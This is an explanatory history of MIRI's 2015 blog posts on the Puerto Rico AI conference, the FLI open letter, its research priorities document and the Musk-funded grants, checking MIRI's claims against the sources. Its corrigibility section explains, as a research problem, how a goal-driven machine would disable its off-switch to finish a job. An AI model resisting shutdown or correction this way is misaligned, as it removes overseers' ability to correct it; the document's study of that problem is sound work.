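# MIRI's blog on the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, the open letter on AI and Elon Musk's grants

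## The conference, MIRI's part in it and what the blog published

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a private conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought together AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, philosophers and a few people who worked on the dangers of very advanced AI. An open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, followed within two weeks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took part in the conference, and its staff wrote about these events on its blog between February 2015 and July 2016. By mid-2015, MIRI's director was describing the conference as the turning point for the whole field.

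MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want. MIRI's *2014 in review* states the aim more ambitiously, saying that since early 2013 the organisation had wanted to help create a new field of research on how to get good outcomes from future AI systems with very general abilities, including the ability to improve themselves. MIRI worried about superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Since nobody could build or test such a system, MIRI's researchers worked mostly with logic and probability theory, on problems they expected the system's designers to face.

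One of these was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who may be unsure about the world but knows every logical consequence of what it believes. A real reasoner can have a program's full source code and still not know what the program will output. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of how confident such a reasoner should be in each possible output.

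The organisation was tiny for such a large aim. It received about $1.2 million in contributions in 2014. According to MIRI's later review of 2015, the research team at the start of that year consisted of Soares, Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher. Patrick LaVictoire joined in March as the fourth member. Soares then moved from research to management, which brought the team back to three, the number given in a July post.

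Luke Muehlhauser had been MIRI's executive director since 2011 when the conference took place. In May MIRI announced that he was leaving for a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Soares succeeded him on 1 June. Soares, a former Google employee, had joined MIRI's staff only in April 2014. Muehlhauser was the main voice of the blog's winter posts, and Soares of the summer ones.

FLI was newer than MIRI, dating from 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark led it, and the San Juan conference was its first. FLI aimed to reduce risks to human survival. Of these, AI had lately caught the public's attention, largely through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book "a dense meditation on artificial intelligence" and a curious best-seller. Bostrom's central fear is that a machine very good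 at planning and science could treat people as resources or competition because the plans that best serve its goal happen to do so, rather than out of malice.

### Four days in San Juan

Outsiders know about the event mainly from its programme, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The scientific organising committee had eleven members, none of them from MIRI. They included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, as well as Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig.

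The conference's funding and organisational support came from FLI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. MIRI had no formal role in planning the conference, but Tallinn was also a MIRI donor. MIRI reported in March 2015 that he was one of three people who had put up $200,000 in matching funds for its summer 2014 fundraiser.

Guests arrived on Friday evening and left after lunch on Monday. On Saturday morning there were four review talks, on law, economics, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and the long-term future of AI. Each theme then had a three-hour session, usually with a few twenty-minute talks and a panel. On Saturday afternoon, the economists discussed how to collect the gains from AI without wrecking the labour market. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was among Sunday morning's speakers on the route to human-level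 AI. Monday's session covered law and ethics, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. The programme also left time between sessions for "free play" and informal discussion on the beach.

The conference turned to MIRI's subject at four on Sunday afternoon, in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. The organisers had saved questions about machines' goals and ethics for this session instead of raising them in the morning. They also asked whether anyone could contain such a system, and whether "friendly AI", a phrase MIRI used for its own research, was possible or likely. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave the talks.

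FLI admitted no journalists and held the meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter, in that it would not share anyone's talk or statements without permission. Robohub (2015), a robotics news site, remarked that some people would call the conference secretive. FLI's page links to the speakers' slides for 13 of the 17 talks, but not for Musk's.

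An outsider can therefore establish who spoke and roughly what most of them presented. The audience's reaction is harder to establish. FLI published no transcript of the panels, and the conversations on the beach were intentionally private, so MIRI's later descriptions of the mood in San Juan rely on the accounts of attendees who had a stake in how the conference went.

### What "took part" means

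Yudkowsky had the most visible role of anyone from MIRI. He sat on the panel of the "Intelligence explosion" session with Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Panellists who had not given a talk usually made brief opening remarks, so Yudkowsky presumably spoke for a few minutes before the general discussion. MIRI's staff gave none of the 17 talks, and the panel is the only item on the programme that could explain why MIRI's review of 2015 lists the conference under "Spoke at five other academic events".

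Muehlhauser, Soares and Katja Grace, also from MIRI, appear with Yudkowsky in the group photograph, whose caption lists nearly eighty names. Grace worked part-time as a MIRI researcher and had started AI Impacts, a project on AI forecasting, with Paul Christiano, according to MIRI's *An improved "AI Impacts" website* (2015). The photograph may not include everyone who attended, but it shows that MIRI's director and two of its three researchers were in San Juan.

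Looking back on his year in *Introductions*, Soares (2015) said he had written six papers for MIRI's technical agenda, "which we compiled in preparation for the Puerto Rico conference". The agenda was a list of open mathematical problems in alignment, with an overview paper and a supporting report on each main area. These areas included logical uncertainty and how an agent could reason reliably about an improved version of itself, whose decisions it cannot predict in detail.

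Most of MIRI's six supporting reports appeared on its blog too late for anyone to read them there before the conference. MIRI announced the third on 9 January, four days after the conference ended. The report on self-improving agents followed on 15 January, and two others came out later that month. On 5 February, in *MIRI's technical agenda*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Soares declared the series complete at eight papers with an annotated bibliography. He may well have circulated drafts earlier, but he does not mention doing so.

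The agenda did reach the audience through Bostrom's slides. A set on the Future of Life Institute's website, apparently from this conference, lists "MIRI research agenda" under "Some lines of attack". This is probably a better measure of MIRI's standing in January 2015 than the absence of a talk, because Bostrom, one of the main speakers, thought the agenda's research problems were worth presenting to the heads of the leading AI laboratories.

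### The posts and their authors

Eight posts bear on MIRI's account of the conference, though some of them hardly touch on it:

- 1 January 2015: Muehlhauser's *January 2015 Newsletter*, for subscribers, on the eve of the event.
- 1 February 2015: Muehlhauser's *February 2015 Newsletter*, for subscribers.
- 22 March 2015: *2014 in review*, Muehlhauser's annual report to donors and other supporters.
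- 31 May 2015: *Introductions*, by Soares, for supporters, on becoming director.
- 1 July 2015: MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, apparently by Soares, for donors.
- 5 July 2015: Bensinger's *July 2015 Newsletter*, for subscribers; Rob Bensinger was MIRI's outreach coordinator.
- 16 July 2015: MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, for donors, the day before the summer fundraiser.
- 29 July 2016: *2015 in review*, for supporters, by Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief operating officer.

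Soares plainly narrates *An Astounding Year*, describing his arrival in San Juan and a later visit to Washington with Stuart Russell, but he may not be its only author. MIRI's September newsletter, in the excerpt that FLI reprinted as *MIRI News* (2015), describes the post as one of a series that "Nate Soares and I wrote" for the fundraiser, and the "I" is Bensinger. The post is therefore fundraising material as well as a participant's recollection.

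None of this enthusiasm appeared on MIRI's blog in January. The first post after the conference, on 7 January, was Muehlhauser's interview about quantum computers, *Matthias Troyer on Quantum Computers*. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published a day later, was a long reply to two critics of Bostrom's book, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle. On 11 January CSER announced the open letter, whose signatories included Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). MIRI's post that day was about the new AI Impacts website. Including the four technical reports, MIRI published seven posts in January after the conference, none of them devoted to it. The posts from 6 February to 22 March include no account of it either.

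The Chatham House Rule cannot have been the whole reason, since it protected what people said, not the fact that they had met. FLI itself publicised the conference. Its *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) opened with the letter and Musk's donation, gave a long list of media coverage and then described the conference.

Muehlhauser's February newsletter covered the same news in two short items under "Other Updates", neither of which mentions the conference. In the first, he reported that top AI scientists and many others had signed an open letter that cited several MIRI papers. In the second, he reported Musk's $10 million and told readers where to apply for a share of it.

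The placement under "Other Updates" is weak evidence of how important Muehlhauser thought the letter and the grants programme were, because he normally put other organisations' news there and both were FLI's projects. In January the section included Horvitz's funding of a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, and in June it included Bostrom's TED talk. The placement does show that in February Muehlhauser presented the letter and the grants as good news from elsewhere. He gave MIRI modest credit and did not claim that they marked a historic turning point.

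Muehlhauser's review of 2014, published seven weeks later, does not mention the conference, the letter or Musk's grants. The review covered the previous calendar year, which largely excuses the omission, but it also included a researcher hired in March 2015 and a book released that month. The conference would have fit naturally in his discussion of public outreach about MIRI's concerns. He wrote that this outreach had "massively increased", mostly through the efforts of others, and named Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Musk, CSER and FLI. He described FLI's contribution only as "substantial outreach".

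MIRI wrote little about the conference on its blog, but by its later account the staff took the event seriously. According to *Grants and fundraisers*, they concluded in January, "shortly after the FLI conference", that money for the field was about to become easier to find, and decided to prepare for growth. Muehlhauser's March review fits this reasonably well. By then some 25 researchers had confirmed their interest in the coming summer's introductory workshops, and MIRI had hired Jesse Galef, who shares a name with the author of FLI's newsletter, to help organise them. But Muehlhauser linked the hiring to a shortage of staff in 2014. According to Bourgon's review, MIRI had already decided to expand its research team before the conference, after signs of rising interest in 2014, and the conference sped up that decision.

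MIRI began to emphasize the conference only when Soares took over. In his introduction at the end of May, he credited it, along with *Superintelligence*, with bringing long-term AI risk into the mainstream. The full account appeared in mid-July, more than six months after the event. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015), an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the outline for another audience of likely donors. Since February, MIRI had gained a new director and won grants from Musk's money, and it was about to ask the public for more. The posts don't show how much each of these contributed to the change of tone.

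A year later, the tone was more restrained again. Bourgon mentioned the conference twice in a very long review, once with Bostrom's book as a source of growing interest in AI safety, and once in a list of academic events, alongside research retreats and a machine-learning conference MIRI had attended.

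## What the open letter endorsed, and how far it endorsed MIRI's research

In July 2015, MIRI told donors about the results of the San Juan conference, mentioning in a single sentence a consensus among AI researchers, a "widely endorsed" open letter and a research document that "cites MIRI's past work extensively". The scientists who endorsed the letter had signed only a short text, but a reader of that sentence could easily think that a great many scientists had endorsed MIRI's research. Someone could sign the letter without agreeing with everything in the longer research document attached to it, and could agree with that whole document without sharing MIRI's view that superintelligence is a serious danger.

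### The letter's argument

The four-paragraph letter, on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page, starts with recent progress in AI. For about twenty years, AI researchers had concentrated on agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. Shared theory, more data and faster computers had brought successes in tasks such as speech recognition and image classification. Once an ability like this has commercial value, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts investment and leads to further improvements. AI will therefore probably affect society more and more. Since civilisation is a product of intelligence, the benefits could be huge, and the drafters thought even an end to disease and poverty was conceivable. They therefore considered it important to study how to get the benefits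 "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

The letter then recommends more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Its last paragraph adds that this research is timely and that people can start on concrete parts of it now. Signatories agreed to this, but they did not promise to do the research, pay for it or slow down any other work, and they gave no opinion on how likely AI was to cause serious harm.

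The words "superintelligence", "catastrophe" and "risk" do not occur in the letter, and its strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, summarised it for FLI just as mildly, as a call to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The "broad consensus" the letter describes is that AI research is progressing steadily and that its impact on society will probably grow.

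The letter comes closest to MIRI's subject when it mentions a 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures at AAAI, the main scientific society for AI. The panel, the only earlier project the letter names, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", the scenario MIRI worried about most, though panel members also agreed that more research on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems would be valuable.

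### Who signed

On 11 January CSER put the number of signatories at over 70, all of them AI scientists or AI safety researchers. Three days later the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) spoke of hundreds of researchers. AAAI's magazine, AI Magazine, printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015), and by then nearly 7,000 people had signed. The text on FLI's page gives a figure of over 8,000, and the page's counter has since reached 11,251. (FLI's page also dates the letter to 28 October 2015, but CSER had published the full text in January.)

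The later totals are weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, because anyone could sign. According to the magazine's editor, the signatories described themselves as filmmakers, health-care professionals and futurists as well as computer scientists. The early names are better evidence. They include AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich; the three founders of DeepMind; and three of the best-known neural network researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. MIRI's five signatories appear together further down the list: Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Grace, Fallenstein and Soares.

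Bart Selman signed the letter despite holding views far from MIRI's. He had spoken in the conference's session on the intelligence explosion and contributed to both the letter and the attached document. But in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he called superintelligence "not that big of a worry for us", though he thought a few people should work on defining the problem. He argued that many problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power helps little, so a machine may be unable in practice to do a task it could do in principle with unlimited resources.

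Selman did worry about systems that are given a high-level goal and reach it in a way nobody anticipated, which is a version of MIRI's problem applied to ordinary software. By July he had become an official research advisor to MIRI, so he evidently saw value in its work. The article was a polemic against alarmist journalism, and he may have been blunter there than he would have been among colleagues. Still, he signed the same open letter as Musk, who feared that some outcomes could be beyond recovery.

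### The research priorities document

The attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), is more substantial, with eight pages of text and 95 references. It began as a draft by Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thank 17 people by name for feedback, including Muehlhauser, so MIRI had a chance to comment on it.

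The authors call AI "beneficial" if it is good for society, and "robust" if its benefits "are guaranteed". They concede that nobody can prove that a system meets this standard. A proof can show that a program satisfies its specification, but nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the specification against. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose makers ask it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

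The first half covers short-term research. It begins with economics (which jobs will computers take over, and when?) and moves on to law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars and the control of autonomous weapons. The computer science comes under four headings:

- Verification: proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave in unwanted ways.
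- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: letting people correct the system once it is running.

The second half covers long-term research and uses the same four headings for systems that would outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

The case for this second half is conditional and fairly modest. Researchers disagree widely about whether such systems will arrive in the foreseeable future, but few would be very confident that the probability is negligible. Some research is therefore justified, just as home insurance is justified even when a fire is unlikely.

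MIRI started from a much stronger premise. Soares and Fallenstein open their overview of the technical agenda, which MIRI released in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), by claiming that, barring catastrophe, "it seems clear" that AI will one day match or exceed human general intelligence. They then argue that most goals would by default set a superintelligent agent against human interests. One can accept the insurance argument and reject both claims. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss superintelligence by name only at the end of the section on long-term control, and mostly by quotation. They quote the sceptical AAAI panel, and then a question from a Stanford study about whether such "dystopic outcomes" are possible.

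The open letter describes the research priorities document as an attachment that "gives many examples" of useful research. When Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published the document in AI Magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they described the signatures as "in support of the research priorities outlined here", which implies a stronger endorsement than the letter's own wording.

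The January version is dated 23 January, twelve days after FLI announced the letter, and cites a report on self-improving agents that MIRI did not announce until 15 January. The first signatories may have seen an earlier draft with much the same references, but one can't assume they endorsed this list of citations.

### Counting the citations

Muehlhauser said in February that the letter cited several MIRI papers. This was a small mistake, since the letter has no references and the citations are all in the attached document. Soares wrote in May that the document cited MIRI's technical agenda "extensively", and in July MIRI used the same word about its "past work". The *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* made the strongest claim, that the document "draws heavily on MIRI's work".

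Eight of the 95 entries in the January reference list are by MIRI authors. One is a 2014 paper on how programs that can read each other's source code might cooperate. The other seven belong to the technical agenda, the same number Soares gave in a LessWrong comment on 6 February. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark included every item on MIRI's page for the agenda, under its later title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, except the annotated bibliography.

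MIRI's papers are a small share of the references, eight out of 95, but most of the references concern economics, law and near-term engineering, on which MIRI had published little. The eight papers are cited only in the long-term half, where they make up about a fifth of the 39 works cited, more than any other research group's. Soares is an author of seven of the 95 references, and Russell, who helped to draft the document, is an author of five.

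*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the overview paper by Soares and Fallenstein, divides the agenda into six topics, all of which appear in the long-term half.

| Topic in MIRI's agenda | The problem | Where the document cites MIRI's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent reason about a world that it is itself part of? | Validity |
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when its behaviour is correlated with that of others? | Validity |
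| Logical uncertainty | How confident should a reasoner be in consequences it has not yet worked out? | Validity |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor whose decisions it cannot predict? | Verification |
| Corrigibility | How can designers build an agent that does not resist correction? | Control |
| Value learning | How can a system learn what people want when nobody can write it down in full? | Validity |

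"Extensively" and "draws heavily" are fair for the long-term half but overstatements for the document as a whole. "Past work" is more misleading, because it suggests that the field had caught up with years of MIRI's publications. The list includes nothing by MIRI's staff from before 2014, and MIRI had compiled seven of the eight papers for the conference.

The later versions differ little on this point. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cut the references to 86 for AI Magazine and to 85 for the preprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but kept all eight MIRI papers. They dropped the only other source on logical uncertainty, a website, leaving MIRI's paper as the sole reference. They also added a passage to the conclusion in which they "vigorously contest" the charge that their agenda is "anti-AI".

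### Corrigibility

The document comes closest to MIRI on corrigibility. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post for FLI, Soares (2015) asked how to build an advanced agent that cooperates when its creators try to correct its design. This is difficult because a rational agent by default has a reason to resist.

Suppose, for example, that a machine scores 10 points for finishing a job and nothing if its operators switch it off first. It can disable the switch, but loses 1 point for doing so. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the operators will use the switch, the machine averages 7 points by leaving it alone and 9 by disabling it, so it disables it. It doesn't need to fear death or want power to do this, because being switched off would stop it from finishing the job.

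The obvious fix, awarding points for being switched off, doesn't fully work. If being switched off earns 12 points, the machine scores more that way than by doing its job, so it will try to get itself switched off. If it earns exactly 10, the machine has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to report that it is broken. The designers want a machine that does its job, accepts correction and keeps correction possible, but it is surprisingly hard to write a scoring rule that produces all three.

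Russell, Dewey and Tegmark present the problem in the same way. Citing Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, they write that avoiding interruption is "a natural subgoal" for a system that picks the actions best suited to completing its task. They note that this becomes a problem if people want to deactivate the system or change how it makes decisions. They take the word "corrigible" from MIRI's paper and support work in this area, saying it "appears tractable and useful". On solutions, they say only that it "may be possible" to design suitable utility functions (scoring rules like the one above) or decision processes, and they point to papers by another researcher, Bill Hibbard, for theoretical frameworks.

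The document is less encouraging about self-improving systems. An agent might try to approve a new version of itself only after proving that the new version's reasoning is sound. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot produce the obvious kind of proof for a successor that reasons with the same system. The document cites MIRI's report and a paper by the mathematician Nik Weaver on this obstacle. It adds that it is "not yet clear" whether anyone can overcome the obstacle, or whether other methods of verification will run into similar trouble.

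The authors divide credit even more clearly on value learning. They cite two MIRI papers on the difficulty of specifying human preferences directly, but they cite Russell's own work for the first remedy they suggest, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, FLI's longer companion list of research topics, thanks Soares and MIRI for the technical agenda and has a section on corrigibility. It also warns in its introduction that some of the questions will turn out to be "less useful or timely than others". A problem's inclusion in either document shows that informed people thought it worth listing, and MIRI could fairly be pleased that they had listed all six of its own. But this does not show that they accepted MIRI's approach to those problems. The priorities document mentions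 MIRI by name in only one sentence, which proposes that future research "could extend or critique" its approach.

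## The grants: who paid, what MIRI received and what it was for

The grants are better evidence of support for MIRI's research than the open letter, because MIRI's proposals had to compete with hundreds of others for limited funding.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after announcing Musk's $10 million. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) set the rules for the first round, which offered about $6 million of this. Applicants could request roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a research project of up to three years, or up to $1.5 million for a new AI policy centre. The research had to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still help if AI became far more capable than it was then, and it wanted projects too speculative or long-term for the usual science funders.

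The grant rules suited MIRI very well. FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) said that applicants needed no academic credentials, so it didn't matter that MIRI was not part of a university.

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in two rounds, a panel made the final choice in late June, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. FLI put the total awarded at about $7 million in *$11M AI safety research program launched* and at $7.1 million in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The 37 grants listed in that report add up to $6,704,830, and FLI's current page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. FLI doesn't explain the differences, but they are too small to change MIRI's share of the total much.

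### Who paid

FLI's announcement credited both Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker then tied to GiveWell, Muehlhauser's new employer. MIRI credited only Musk, writing the same day, "The money comes from Elon Musk's extraordinary donation of $10M." This was probably shorthand, since Musk had paid for most of the programme, but it left out about a sixth of the money. Three days later, *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) credited both funders.

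Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. FLI was choosing all the projects at once, so every one-year project it funded would leave some of the money for the second and third years unallocated. Open Philanthropy's contribution allowed FLI to fund shorter projects without this problem. Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped to rework the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year schedule.

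About eight of the eventual 37 winners were below the funding cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Open Philanthropy does not name them, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of MIRI's grants depended on its money.

FLI paid its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, and a committee reviewed each project's progress before each renewal. FLI warned applicants that the committee would probably reduce some grants and end others.

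### What MIRI won

MIRI announced four grants on 1 July, but only two of them were its own.

| Grant | Lead researcher | Purpose | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 over three years | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Workshops and research on MIRI's technical agenda | MIRI |
| $49,310 | Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts, the forecasting project | MIRI, for AI Impacts |
| $36,750 | Ramana Kumar, Cambridge, with Fallenstein | Self-reference in a program that checks proofs | MIRI, on Kumar's behalf |
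| $227,212 | Owain Evans, Oxford, with Jessica Taylor, a new MIRI recruit | Learning what people want from their imperfect behaviour | Evans's institution |

The first two add up to $299,310, the amount MIRI said it had won and a little over 4 per cent of the programme's total. Two weeks later, in *An Astounding Year*, MIRI rounded this to $300,000. Including Ramana Kumar's grant, MIRI administered $336,060. All four grants total $563,272, or about 8 per cent of the programme. The larger figures show how well connected MIRI was, but they overstate how much the reviewers gave to its own projects.

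Bostrom's new research centre received $1.5 million, five times as much as MIRI. But Fallenstein's grant tied for fourth place among the 32 grants for research projects, behind those of Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Percy Liang, all established university researchers. The panel would not have given Fallenstein this much if it had thought MIRI's agenda was a waste of time. It also funded work on self-driving cars, financial markets and autonomous weapons, so it was supporting MIRI's approach as one of many that might prove useful.

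### The effect on MIRI's budget

MIRI wrote in *2015 in review* that it had received $166,943 from FLI in 2015 and expected about $80,000 in each of the next two years. Subtracting the grants for AI Impacts and Ramana Kumar leaves $80,883, so MIRI had probably received those two grants in full and a first instalment of the large grant.

The FLI money was about 10.5 per cent of MIRI's $1,584,109 in contributions that year, and the part for MIRI's own technical research was only about 5 per cent.

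Contributions had risen by 28 per cent from the $1,237,557 that MIRI reported for 2014. Without the FLI money, they would have risen by about 14.5 per cent. If MIRI had also not received an anonymous donor's one-time gift of $219,000, they would have fallen by about 3 per cent.

That calculation is a little unfair to MIRI, which had also lost some large donors. The investor Peter Thiel stopped supporting it in 2015, after his foundation had given about $250,000 the year before. Jed McCaleb had given about $105,000 in 2014, which MIRI regarded as part of a one-off donation. In its first year, the FLI money replaced about two-thirds of what Thiel's foundation had been giving. That was valuable, but the loss of Thiel's support makes the grants look less like a windfall than they did in MIRI's July posts, which did not mention him.

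MIRI still had to raise most of its money from donors, and that summer it changed how it asked them. It had usually run matching fundraisers, in which large donors promise to match what others give, up to a limit. The summer 2014 drive had brought in about $400,000 this way. MIRI now conceded that most of its large donors would happily give even if no one else did. In that case, a small donor's $100 does not bring in another $100, and the match is mostly a way to create excitement. GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn had raised similar doubts.

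For the 2015 drive, MIRI (2015) published five targets and described what it would do with the money at each:

- $250,000: hire one to three more researchers.
- $500,000: expand to a core team of ten and take on side projects.
- $1.5 million: recruit top mathematicians from around the world.
- $3 million: strengthen its basic operations and build up reserves.
- $6 million: start a second research team with a different approach to alignment.

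The drive raised $632,011, according to the annual review (MIRI had first reported $631,957, from 263 donors). This met the second target but fell far short of the third. The drive was MIRI's most successful fundraiser up to then and raised more than twice what MIRI had won from FLI for up to three years of work.

The grants may have indirectly helped MIRI raise money. MIRI's appeal mentioned Musk's donation near the top, and a donor could reasonably take a peer-reviewed grant as a sign of quality. MIRI published nothing showing how many people gave for this reason.

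### What the grants produced

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the grant period began on 1 September 2015, the date on which FLI was due to pay out the money. The grant to Ramana Kumar therefore did not pay for "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", a paper he wrote with Fallenstein on the same subject as the grant. They presented it in late August, and MIRI had already announced the technique and released the code in July. The paper may, however, have helped Kumar to win the grant. HOL is a family of programs that help people write and check proofs in higher-order logic. The paper shows how to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, so long as none of them can keep passing a task down the chain forever. This partly avoids the obstacle from Gödel's theorem that the research priorities document had described.

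Ramana Kumar wanted to use the grant to build toy agents that apply such ideas when deciding whether to modify themselves. In September 2016, FLI published a page on each project, written by Revathi Kumar. The page on this project, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), lists two events he took part in and no publications.

Ramana Kumar gave a fuller account to Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. His team had tried an approach called model polymorphism in Botworld, a simulated world designed by MIRI. An agent using this approach proves that an action is safe for some number of further steps, rather than forever, and the proof doesn't depend on what the number is. Proving a theorem about several rounds of this in HOL turned out to be "a massive undertaking". The team built much of the groundwork and got a better idea of what a full proof would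 take, which seems a fair return on $36,750.

The large grant has the most impressive list of results. In *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (2016), Revathi Kumar calls "logical induction", a line of research led by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, the largest of them. It addresses the problem of logical uncertainty from MIRI's agenda. Two requirements seem obvious:

- The reasoner should respect the logical relations it knows about. If a program cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should not add up to more than 1.
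- It should learn from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, it should expect 3 and 8 to turn up equally often, even without a proof.

Around the end of 2015 MIRI had one algorithm for each requirement, but the two appeared incompatible. Logical induction satisfies both requirements. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, though theirs is much too slow for practical use. Their algorithm learns to assign high probabilities to provable statements long before anyone could produce the proofs, and it can trust its own future beliefs without paradox.

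The timing fits the grant, but MIRI's other donors must have covered much of the cost of this research. FLI was paying MIRI about $80,000 a year for it, while MIRI received about twenty times as much in total contributions.

The same is true of the other papers on the list. Andrew Critch of MIRI proved that programs with limited computing power can cooperate safely in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's source code. Earlier proofs applied only to idealised programs that no computer could run. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that agents learning about each other at the same time can come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing strategy alone. Their proof uses the theory of "reflective oracles", which MIRI had announced in July 2015, so only the new application belongs to the grant period.

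MIRI made less progress on corrigibility, the first aim in Fallenstein's proposal, though the research priorities document had said that work on it looked tractable. In its review of 2015, MIRI called its progress limited and wondered whether the problem was harder than it had thought. A year into the grant, Fallenstein's team hoped that logical induction would help, because it can describe operators who are unsure what their own code implies.

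The AI Impacts grant paid for a part-time researcher for about a year. In *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (2016), Revathi Kumar describes a survey in which 352 AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at almost everything by 2060. When Grace's team asked a very similar question in another way, the researchers gave a date 75 years later, which is a good reason not to rely on either date. Grace also looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and found that large ones were rare. The most extreme was nuclear weapons, which made thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate in a single step. However, she had begun that study before the grant, and by then had also finished a first estimate of the brain's computing performance.

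Evans's project addressed a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's method for value learning. The usual algorithms assume that people act optimally. If a dieter walks past a cake shop and gives in to temptation, such an algorithm infers that the dieter wanted cake all along. Evans and his colleagues built false beliefs and impulsiveness into the model, so that it could infer a person's preferences and weaknesses together. They tested it in small simulated worlds, as Revathi Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, and then asked hundreds of people online to judge the same behaviour. The model's inferences were similar to those people's judgements.

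*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) acknowledges FLI's grant, along with money from two American military research agencies. A conference accepted the paper in the autumn of 2015, so the team had probably done much of the work before FLI paid them anything. An online textbook that Evans began in spring 2016 is a clearer product of the grant. MIRI announced this grant because of Taylor's collaboration. FLI's page doesn't mention her, though it lists one of her papers under Fallenstein's grant.

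### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the competition overall. It found the applicants impressive and the review panel strong, and thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety. It also considered these grants the first set aimed explicitly at getting mainstream academics to work on AI safety.

Its reservations were mostly about haste. Some applicants were unsure what research was eligible, and others did not know whether to negotiate with their universities over FLI's 15 per cent limit on overheads. FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, although its original call had given $100,000 as the bottom of the range. The advice seems to have had an effect, since ten of the 32 project grants were below that figure, three of them by less than $2,000.

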